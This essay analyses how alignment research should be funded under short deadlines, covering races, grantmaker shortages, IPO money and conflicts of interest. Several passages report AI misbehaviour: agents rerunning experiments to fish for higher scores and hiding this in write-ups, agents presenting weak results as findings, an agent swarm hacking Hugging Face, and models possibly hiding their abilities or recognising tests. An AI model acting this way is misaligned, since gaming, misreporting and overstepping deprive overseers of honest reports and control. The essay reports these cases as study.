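Pressure to finish first can lower the quality of research even when nobody has agreed to a lower standard. The economists Hill and Stein studied this in *Race to the Bottom* (2025), using structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data, which let Hill and Stein measure quality separately from the protein's importance.

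The researchers first estimated each project's potential by predicting how many citations it would attract, using only facts that scientists knew before they started. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

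Quality might fall as potential rises because important proteins are harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide range of structures and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less with potential in those groups, which suggests that racing explains at least part of the decline. In a survey experiment across several scientific fields, researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project with strong competition.

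Later teams redid much of the poor work and recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For a protein that a drug developer urgently needs, having a rough structure two months early could be worth more than $120,000. A funder with a hard deadline, though, may have no time to redo the work, and in fields without an objective score, people may not realise that it needs redoing.

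A race can also change which projects researchers choose. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, give the example of a vaccine worth 10 units and a treatment worth 6. Once either exists, the other is worth half as much, because fewer people need it. Inventing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the treatment first yields 6 + 5 = 11, so the public is better off if the vaccine comes first. But if the treatment is much quicker to develop, a company with many rivals will prefer it, because that company is unlikely to make the second invention.

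Bryan and colleagues fitted their model to data on companies that worked on COVID-19 between January and June 2020. They estimated that, in the best arrangement for society, 74 percent more companies would have worked on vaccines and 17 percent more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap arose because companies earn only part of what a vaccine is worth to the public. Even if companies had earned all of it, a gap of 10.2 percent would have remained, which the economists attribute to racing.

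A funder can make this problem worse by raising the rewards for every kind of project, since larger rewards attract more competitors. Bryan and colleagues suggest promising to buy the more valuable invention, subsidising work on it or letting companies develop it jointly. Hill and Stein's results also suggest that a funder paying rival teams at the same time should reward careful work by the runner-up, so that the teams have less reason to cut corners.

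Quick, modest projects can still be the right choice. Dexamethasone, a repurposed drug, was saving lives six months before the first vaccine was authorised. The model in Bryan and colleagues' paper assumes that adding researchers can speed up any project without limit, so that enough companies can produce even a difficult invention quickly. Real research often takes time that adding people cannot shorten. If a hard deadline is a year away, a treatment that takes six months may be worth more than a better vaccine that takes three years.

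### When a weak project costs more than its grant

Funders can tolerate weak projects that waste only money, because one success can make up for many failures. But the small COVID-19 trials also used up available patients, and some weak research leads people to do harmful things.

Suppose a funder values a result at $100 million, and a $1 million project has a 3 percent chance of producing it. The expected benefit is $3 million, which exceeds the project's cost. But if the project takes patients from a stronger trial and lowers that trial's chance of success from 60 to 56 percent, the expected loss is $4 million, more than the project's expected benefit. Even if it takes no patients from other trials, it might have a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a useless treatment effective. If acting on that mistake would do $60 million of harm, the expected harm is $3 million, which cancels the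 expected benefit.

| What happens if the project is weak | Expected benefit | Grant | Other expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It produces nothing | $3 million | $1 million | None | $2 million |
| It takes patients from a stronger trial | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | −$2 million |
| It may give false assurance | $3 million | $1 million | $3 million | −$1 million |

Small grants are a good safeguard against wasted money, but they would not solve either of the last two problems. Even a project that cost nothing would do more harm than good if it took the patients, and as much harm as good if it risked giving false assurance.

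When patients or another input are scarce, the funder can require weaker teams to join a larger study, as RECOVERY's hospitals did, or limit them to work that does not need that input. It should also weigh a project's expected benefit against what the input would achieve elsewhere. An application for $50,000 and 300 patients may set back other research much more than one for $1 million and a computer.

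The strength of evidence needed to avoid false assurance depends on what people will do with the result. A weak study can be worth funding if it only suggests which drug to test next, since a later trial will catch the mistake. An equally weak study is dangerous if a regulator will treat it as proof that a vaccine is safe for millions of people, or a company will treat it as proof that an AI system is safe to release. Before approving a quick study, a funder should ask who will act on a favourable result and whether anyone will check it first.

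## How alignment funders have responded to short deadlines

Alignment funders who think little time remains have mostly responded by giving more money and shortening their procedures. They still turn down many proposals, and the largest funder says staff time is its main constraint. Nobody can judge the results yet, because most of the large, fast grants were made in 2026.

### Bigger and faster grants

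Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (programmes that bring new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker can handle more grants and applicants wait less. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder has also cut steps that caused delay, especially for proposals clearly above its funding bar. Those proposals are a sensible place to start because more checking is least likely to change the decision on them.

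Coefficient Giving's fastest published example is an initial grant of $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Other mathematicians had in effect done much of the vetting already by awarding Tsimerman the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, although a medal is weak evidence of whether someone can run an institute. Coefficient Giving chose this example to show how fast it can be, so its ordinary grants may take much longer.

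Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to start Resolution, a research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. This is staged funding with an unusually large first stage. The conditions test whether Resolution can grow, which is easier to measure than whether its research is working.

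Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* acknowledges that all of them could fail, but any success would give developers more confidence in a superintelligent system before they trained it. This is parallel funding inside one organisation, so the same leaders may favour similar ideas in every project, as Scherer warns. Resolution can fund some outside researchers, which may reduce that risk, but its budget for this is small.

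Coefficient Giving also urges organisations it already supports to ask for more, including money for computing and for salaries that can attract the best people. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These grants need less vetting because the funder has watched the organisations work. Coefficient Giving also thinks money is worth more to these organisations today than in two years, because they take time to hire and plan.

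Despite this growth, the funder expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. A good proposal may be worth the money but not the staff time it would take from a better one.

### Slower and smaller funds

The Alignment Project is a more conventional programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and later contributions brought the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

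Staff assessed every application and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board made the final assessment. Sixty projects, about 7 percent of the original applications, received funding. Because of the first stage, about 700 unsuccessful applicants didn't have to write a full proposal, though about two in five of the shortlisted applicants were also turned down.

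This process involves more people than Coefficient Giving's, and its rounds are about a year apart. A team that misses a round may lose more time waiting for the next than to the review itself. The whole £27 million (about $36 million) is also less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

Other funds have found ways to decide faster without a large permanent staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hires people who know the field as temporary grantmakers, who, according to one of them, investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions of dollars. Manifund, a website through which individuals can give out other people's money, is a partner in a $1 million round that offers grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and aims to decide within weeks. Large foundations are poorly suited to grants this small, because their legal and administrative work depends more on the number of grants than on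 the size of each one.

### Why money waits for grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says it has more good work than its grantmakers have time to do. Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May 2026 to recruit more of them. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving away $1 billion a year takes between 10 and 33 grantmakers.

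Alignment funders spend part of their time judging proposals and renewing old grants, and the rest creating organisations. To create one, they have to decide what the field lacks, find a founder and help that person get started. Muehlhauser's examples of missing projects include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors. Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application, but Muehlhauser's team shifted towards it because many important gaps had attracted no good applications. The team closed an open call for proposals to free up staff time, though it would have preferred to keep the call open as well.

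Several people who replied to Muehlhauser doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. One asked why Coefficient Giving wanted more of them when it could investigate each grant less thoroughly. The most direct reply was that funders in the field already seemed to be investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier, but the person who wrote it was unsure and admitted that this didn't fully answer the question. The questioner suggested a better answer, that seeking out founders produces much better grants than judging applications. If so, the shortage is mainly of people who can seek out founders.

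A former temporary grantmaker for SFF raised a different problem. This person could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research. If SFF could support such organisations after a short investigation, why were they still short of money? Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the previous year. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap:

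- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It would use the extra money productively, but not well enough to meet the funding bar.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient Giving cannot investigate every such claim every few months.
- It is in the queue, and no one has time to look at it soon.

Only the last two reasons show a shortage of grantmakers. More staff at Coefficient Giving would not give an organisation a second funder or help an organisation that falls below the funding bar.

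Another critic estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would have only about three organisations to look after. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the estimate of workers was too low, and that a better comparison would count the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. This is a reasonable answer, but nobody knows how many such people there are, so it is hard to check whether there is a shortage of grantmakers.

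The funder's own hiring also affects the shortage. It extended its application deadline because it had too few applications, and eventually received more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser says the funder often hires fewer people than planned because few candidates meet its standard and managers have little time to supervise. Readers suggested that it hire the runners-up or hire more managers.

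Muehlhauser's own figures support the readers. If an empty post leaves $30 million unspent for a year, a runner-up who could place only half of it well would still add $15 million in good grants. The funder would be right to leave the post empty if the runner-up would take up too much of a stronger grantmaker's time or make harmful grants that nobody caught. But several of Muehlhauser's colleagues joined during or soon after university and were directing large sums within 18 months. Although they were a carefully chosen few, they show that a good grantmaker doesn't always need years of experience.

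New foundations could worsen the staff shortage at existing ones. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away a colleague to lead its work on preventing and treating disease (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Hiring from another funder only moves staff around, whereas paying outside experts to review grants part time or training more people to do the work would add capacity.

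### When the new money can be spent

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that depend on Anthropic's shares. The table values all three at the listing price.

| Source | Approximate value | When it could be spent |
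|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching shares | $66 billion | Employees can sell or give away most of their shares from spring 2027 |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $112 billion | Some shares from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These values can change quickly. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. Many employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years.

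It is also unclear how much of the new fund will go to alignment research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that its safety research has commercial value as well as public benefit, so the company keeps that work in-house. The fund might instead make large donations to established charities or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

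Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year. It also plans to spend $25 billion "in the years ahead" on curing diseases and on what it calls AI resilience. The resilience programme was then finalising its first grants, worth more than $130 million. One of its four areas is research on the safety of AI models, including alignment. The others are biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

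Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the planned Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion, and only 2 percent went to alignment research, the field would get $740 million a year, about three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But Berger says there is basically no way to know what so many separate donors will do. The historian Benjamin Soskis notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

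Some of the founders' shares may not be available for a year. In the earlier example with a two-year deadline, starting a year late cut the stronger team's chance of success from 63 to 39 percent. Donors who already have cash can fund alignment research during the next year, which the new donors mostly cannot do. They could also pay for that research now in exchange for an Anthropic employee's promise to support their other causes later. The promise would need to be for a good deal more than the cash, because the shares might fall and the employee might change their mind.

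Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly so that organisations will be ready to use the new money well. An organisation that has already hired managers and set up its accounts can use a large grant much sooner than a new organisation can. But if the money never comes, organisations that grew quickly may have to lay people off. A funder can reduce that risk by promising several years of support and by asking each organisation which costs it could cut if no new donors appeared.

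### When AI companies pay

Much of this money will come from people who grow richer when AI companies do well. Alignment research may find that a company's model is unsafe, or that the company should delay releasing it. A donor who holds shares in the company would lose money if such a finding lowered the share price. Grant recipients may also avoid awkward questions in the hope of another grant, even if the donor never asks them to.

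The structure of Anthropic's fund strengthens this link. The board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50 percent, so the company's growth affects both how many shares the fund holds and what they are worth. This is meant to share the benefits of that growth with the public. But research that slowed the company's growth would also reduce the money available for charity, possibly including money for more research.

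Coefficient Giving has a less direct form of this problem. Its co-founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provide most of its money, and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that the couple had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The move addresses personal gain, but the nonprofit would still have more to give if Anthropic's shares rose. Berger rejects the description of Coefficient Giving as the "Anthropic Foundation".

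Independent funding can be especially useful after an accident. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the incident. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, so it did not depend on OpenAI's goodwill to stay open. This gave readers more reason to trust its conclusions than if OpenAI had been its main source of income.

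Refusing all company money would be too strict. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its total funding, and Anthropic also contributes. Outside experts help choose which research to fund, and no single contributor provides most of the money. These arrangements are good enough for much research, such as mathematical proofs, which other mathematicians can check no matter who paid for them. Company money is more dangerous when it pays for a judgement that the company's own model is safe, because few outsiders can check the judgement and a mistake would give false assurance. Independent donors could therefore do the most good by paying for audits and evaluations, leaving companies to pay for work that others can easily check.

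### Giving sooner or keeping standards

People who want donors to give sooner argue that a grant made in 2026 can achieve things that a grant made in 2028 cannot, because new researchers need time to learn the field and new organisations need time to build a reputation. Small donors can start unusual projects that a large foundation would avoid, and the projects that succeed can later ask the foundation for much more. If the deadline is later than donors feared, they will have lost little by giving early, because plenty of new money will have arrived by then.

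That last point depends on the new money arriving. If Anthropic's shares collapsed or its founders changed their minds, the field might badly need the money it had spent on weak projects in 2026. Most of the other arguments hold even if the money never arrives, since nobody can buy a researcher's two years of experience later.

The case for keeping standards is that funders judge grants less well when money is plentiful. Funders copy one another, because a project that others support feels safe. Busy staff choose polished proposals over strange ones that may be better. Researchers spend their time meeting donors, and donors start to approve grants because they need to spend money. Funders also rarely write down why they made a grant or how it turned out, so they may repeat their mistakes on a larger scale.

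Long investigations don't prevent most of these dangers. Slow committees also copy one another and prefer polished applications. A grantmaker can record the reasons for a grant in an hour and review the result a year later. A funder could keep both safeguards while making much faster decisions.

The value of speed depends on the effects of bad grants. Suppose 40 percent of applications are good. A thorough investigation takes a grantmaker four weeks and is right 90 percent of the time, while a quick one takes a week and is right 75 percent of the time. Each grant costs $1 million, and a good project produces $3 million of benefit. The table shows what one grantmaker achieves on average in 48 weeks.

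| | Thorough investigations | Quick investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Applications judged | 12 | 48 |
| Good projects funded | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Bad projects funded | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Net value if bad projects only waste money | $7.9 million | $21.6 million |
| Net value if each bad project also does $4 million of harm | $5.0 million | −$7.2 million |

Quick investigations are much better if bad projects only waste money, even though a third of the grants go to bad projects. Slow investigations are better once a bad project does more than about $2.1 million of harm on average. A funder should sort proposals by the harm they could do and investigate only the dangerous ones slowly. It can probably approve a small grant quickly if the money lets a mathematician spend six months on a theoretical problem. It needs to take much more care with a project that will certify AI models as safe or one that could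 help companies build more powerful systems.

Spending more weeks reviewing a grant does not always reveal the harm it could do. One of Muehlhauser's critics thought that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, presumably because the company later helped lead the race to build more powerful AI. A grantmaker could have asked on the first day what OpenAI might do if it succeeded. That question would have been more useful than checking more references or looking more closely at the budget, neither of which would have predicted the company's later role.

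### Recruiting as Bush did

A third response is to seek out stronger researchers rather than debate how many weaker proposals to accept. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, urges funders to approach senior researchers directly, as Vannevar Bush did. It calls the usual method "pull", in which a funder publishes a form and waits for applications. With "push", the funder decides what it needs, finds people doing closely related work and asks what it would take for them to switch.

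The essay's example comes from cryptography, where Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed a way to design protocols for opponents who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. Researchers working on how to verify agreements about AI have adopted it, but the essay's author could find no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to continue the work. A phone call would cost almost nothing, and even if the two refused, they might suggest a former student.

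Open calls can attract senior people too. The Alignment Project's first round brought in the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. It also funded the Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. The essay itself notes that the project supports several cryptographers. This is better evidence for adding direct recruitment to open calls than for replacing them.

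Recruiting founders also won't solve the shortage of grantmakers in the short run, because it takes more of their time. It is a better use of that time when fewer good applications are waiting. In the example above, quick investigations produced more value because there were 48 applications to judge. If there were only 12, thorough investigations would produce $7.9 million of net value and quick ones $5.4 million. But the quick ones would leave the grantmaker 36 weeks to look for founders. Finding two good new projects in that time would add $4 million, so quick investigations combined with recruiting would produce more value than thorough investigations.

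Nobody has published good evidence on whether grantmakers can find founders at that rate. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, much of it with people from outside the team's network. One sceptic wanted more evidence before joining a funder to do this work, since most attempts to build a field are difficult. Another reader, who had worked on starting new organisations, thought founding one organisation was usually more effective than persuading others to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision and talented people are often already doing something just as useful.

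Bush also had advantages that alignment funders lack. He had the president's support, and most scientists wanted to help win the war. An alignment funder has to persuade people who may doubt that there is a deadline, and it competes with AI companies that pay very high salaries. It can offer good pay and plenty of computing power, as Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to do. It can also promise several years of support, since a professor is unlikely to redirect a research group for a one-year grant.

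A funder that closes its open call can easily overlook what it loses, because it never hears from the people it would have found that way. OSRD used a university survey as well as its leaders' personal contacts. An alignment funder could keep a one-page form open all year and pay a few outside researchers to read the replies. Its own grantmakers would then see only the promising replies and could spend most of their time on recruiting.

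## Which alignment work can go to weaker teams

A funder of alignment research can't simply copy OSRD or Operation Warp Speed. It has to guess its deadline, and companies and governments may still change that deadline. It has no equivalent of a vaccine trial to show that a method works, and AI systems may soon do some of the research. These differences affect which jobs a weaker team can safely take on.

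### A deadline that policy may move

The AI Futures Model's median forecast for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is mid-2030. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and calculated that the results would move this date to late 2028 if recent progress continued and carried over to research at the leading companies. They call this a naive extrapolation. Superintelligence is also only a rough stand-in for the deadline, since less capable systems might do irreversible harm too.

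The 19-month gap between these dates makes only a modest difference to a funder choosing between teams. If the funder treats the dates as average times to an unknown deadline, 43 and 24 months from December 2026, the longest worthwhile wait for the stronger team in the earlier example falls from about 7 months to about 5.

Progress may already be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to internal data. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

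Governments and companies could also push the deadline back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures delayed the use of finished models, which is easier than delaying research on the next ones. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The version quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatures.

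In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He opposes a general pause. In November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, has delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

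These waiting periods would probably delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a model of how fast AI might improve itself. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, more roughly estimates an 84-day delay from the 14-day wait, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each pause. Häggström thinks even that delay is hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop.

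If an average deadline of 24 months were extended by 126 days, it would be worth waiting only about two weeks longer for the stronger team. A government agency could extend the waiting period, which might matter much more. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. A funder would be unwise to hold back grants in the hope of more time, since work started early is still useful if the deadline moves.

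A funder could also pay for work on delaying the deadline, such as ways to check whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace. An extra month would help every alignment team. But this work is a poor fit for weaker teams, because a vague or badly run campaign could turn officials against better proposals later.

### No agreed test of success

Alignment is harder to measure than a vaccine's effectiveness, which researchers could judge by counting how many people fell ill in each group. Alignment researchers can observe how a model behaves in tests, but it may behave differently when it has more power or recognises that nobody is testing it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training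 has made the models safer or just better at those tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how uncertain the evidence is even when a company has full access to its own models. It lists several limitations: models may be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, they may recognise tests more often, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow. The company still concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

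Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

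If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, its safety is no reason to expect stronger models to be safe. A funder therefore needs to ask what a favourable result would show about stronger models. The funder may also have to judge a project by whether other researchers can find its flaws, because no one can say for certain that it has succeeded.

### What AI can do for researchers

If AI will soon make some research much cheaper, a funder might do better to wait than to pay a weaker team now. The evidence on whether it will is mixed, and the differences between the studies help show which work might become cheaper.

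Jaffe and Sherburn's test favours waiting. They gave AI models eight research problems, including one on making models resist hostile prompts. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. They recruited 24 human experts for the same job and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to get equally good results. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

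But each problem came with a quick and reliable way to score solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The models also judged results less carefully than the best human experts, who began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. One of the strongest models, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

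Two other studies gave AI agents more of the researcher's job, and the agents did much worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method that matched one people had recently published. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the two, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until luck produced a higher score. The other model, Fable 5, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

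In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. The agents tested their ideas on small, partly invented datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent. The original authors knew they were grading AI-written papers and may have preferred their own approach, so their grades could be harsh.

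These studies are compatible because AI is already very good at improving a score that someone else has chosen, but much weaker at deciding what to measure and whether the answer means anything. That is a serious limitation in alignment research, where there is no agreed score. The limitation may not last long, since the two less favourable studies mostly used models that companies have since replaced, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in a METR update that the abilities needed for AI research are advancing fast and becoming harder to test. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two of the most capable available in November, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

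Starting now would be quicker than waiting, even if AI progressed very fast. Suppose a project would need 12 months of experiments with today's AI, and new models double the speed of that work every three months.

| Choice | Project finishes after | Time the team spends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and switch to each new model | 5.8 months | 5.8 months |
| Wait six months, then start | 8.3 months | 2.3 months |

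Waiting saves 3.5 months of the team's time but delivers the result 2.5 months later. Waiting makes sense if the team has something more urgent to do that AI won't speed up and the result will still arrive before the deadline. AI would speed up most real projects less than this, because people still have to choose the question and check the answer.

AI agents are like a weaker team in some ways, because they are cheap and available now but their reports are unreliable. A junior team that mainly offers engineering skill now competes for funding with agents that can do much of the same work for a few hundred dollars. Someone has to check what the agents produce, so an inexperienced researcher who notices when a result is probably luck is now more worth funding.

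### What "weaker" used to look like

The Long-term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on AI and other catastrophic risks, has published fictionalised versions of applications it narrowly accepted or rejected. These roughly show the weakest alignment projects a specialist funder would consider before the large increase in funding in 2026.

| Project | Grant | Applicants' record |
|---|---|---|
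| Test set for goal-directed behaviour in language models | $65,000 for three people for three months | Had contributed more than 25,000 test cases to public tests |
| Study of how to detect deception in language models | $60,000 for six months | Published at leading machine-learning conferences |
| Replacing parts of a model with readable programs | $6,000 for weekend work | Published, with a full-time job in industry |
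| Building a community of AI safety researchers in Southeast Asia | $50,000 for a year | Had grown the group from 20 to more than 250 people |
| Doctorate on predicting AI behaviour | $175,000 for three years | Had tested large language models for safety |

The "weaker" applicants here seem to have been able people with small projects, often without a strong institution behind them. The Long-term Future Fund had a reason to make them look good, since it was asking for donations at the time, and one reader complained that the fund hadn't revealed which projects it accepted.

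All five grants together would cost $356,000, about 1/450 of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. A large funder could easily afford to lose that much on failed projects. So the main reasons to refuse such grants now are that the projects would take up experts' time or that their mistakes might mislead people.

### Sorting the work

A funder can judge most alignment work by asking whether it divides into separate parts, whether others can check it easily, and whether a mistake could give false assurance. The answers below are rough, and projects of the same kind may differ.

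| Work | Divisible? | Checkable? | Risk of false assurance | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building test sets | Yes | Mostly | Moderate | Accept weaker teams |
| Replication | Yes | Yes | Low | Accept weaker teams |
| Interpretability experiments | Yes | Partly | Moderate | Accept weaker teams for small studies, and let large automated searches wait |
| Theory | Seldom | Proofs yes, assumptions no | High if a developer relies on it | Recruit strong people |
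| Safety evaluations of deployed models | Partly | Problems yes, all-clears no | High | Recruit strong people |
| Training new researchers | Yes, up to the number of mentors | Slowly | Low | Recruit mentors first, and train only if enough time is left |

### Test sets and replications

A *test set* is a collection of problems or situations that researchers use to measure a model's behaviour. Different people can write different problems, and a reviewer can usually spot a bad one faster than the author could write it. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task, then had people and AI agents try to cheat on it and a person attempt it honestly. A funder could pay weaker teams to write problems and a stronger team to review them this way. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI, which built the test that Owen and Bye describe.

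A poor test set could make a dangerous model look safe. Developers may train their models on the problems, or the problems may measure something unimportant. Review can reduce this danger, as can keeping the problems secret, which Jaffe and Sherburn did. But a pass should still count for much less than a failure. If a model lies on a test, researchers have found a real example of lying, but if it tells the truth, they know only that it did so on those problems.

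*Replication*, or repeating earlier research to see whether the result holds up, suits weaker teams even better because they can compare their work with a published answer. Some of the most useful work is simple, such as running an experiment ten more times to see how much the result varies by chance. Kirgis and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the AI Security Institute, repeated one of their two experiments with a different model and different software. Nearly all of the same failures appeared, which made it less likely that the first set-up had caused them.

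When a weak team fails to reproduce a result, it may be hard to tell whether the original was wrong or the team made a mistake. A funder can reduce this problem by first asking the team to reproduce a result that several others have confirmed. The funder should also expect AI to take over the routine parts of replication. Researchers already test agents on reproducing published studies from the original code and data, so a few people supervising agents may soon do more than a large team working by hand. That is a reason to make replication grants short, but not to delay them, because other researchers may be building on a false result in the meantime.

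### Interpretability and theory

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Many experiments are small and separate, and one team's failure rarely affects another's work. The weekend project on the Long-term Future Fund's list shows how to make such work checkable. The researcher planned to replace pieces of a model's internal representation with short, readable programs and measure how much worse the model then performed. A large drop in performance would mean the programs were a bad explanation.

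Researchers can also produce a convincing but wrong explanation, which might lead a developer to trust a model because its reasoning looks harmless. The Alignment Project's grant to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raises a similar question. UK AISI says LawZero is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Whether the written reasoning actually determines the system's answers will matter a lot. A weaker team can help by testing a particular explanation, but it shouldn't decide that an explanation is good enough to rely on.

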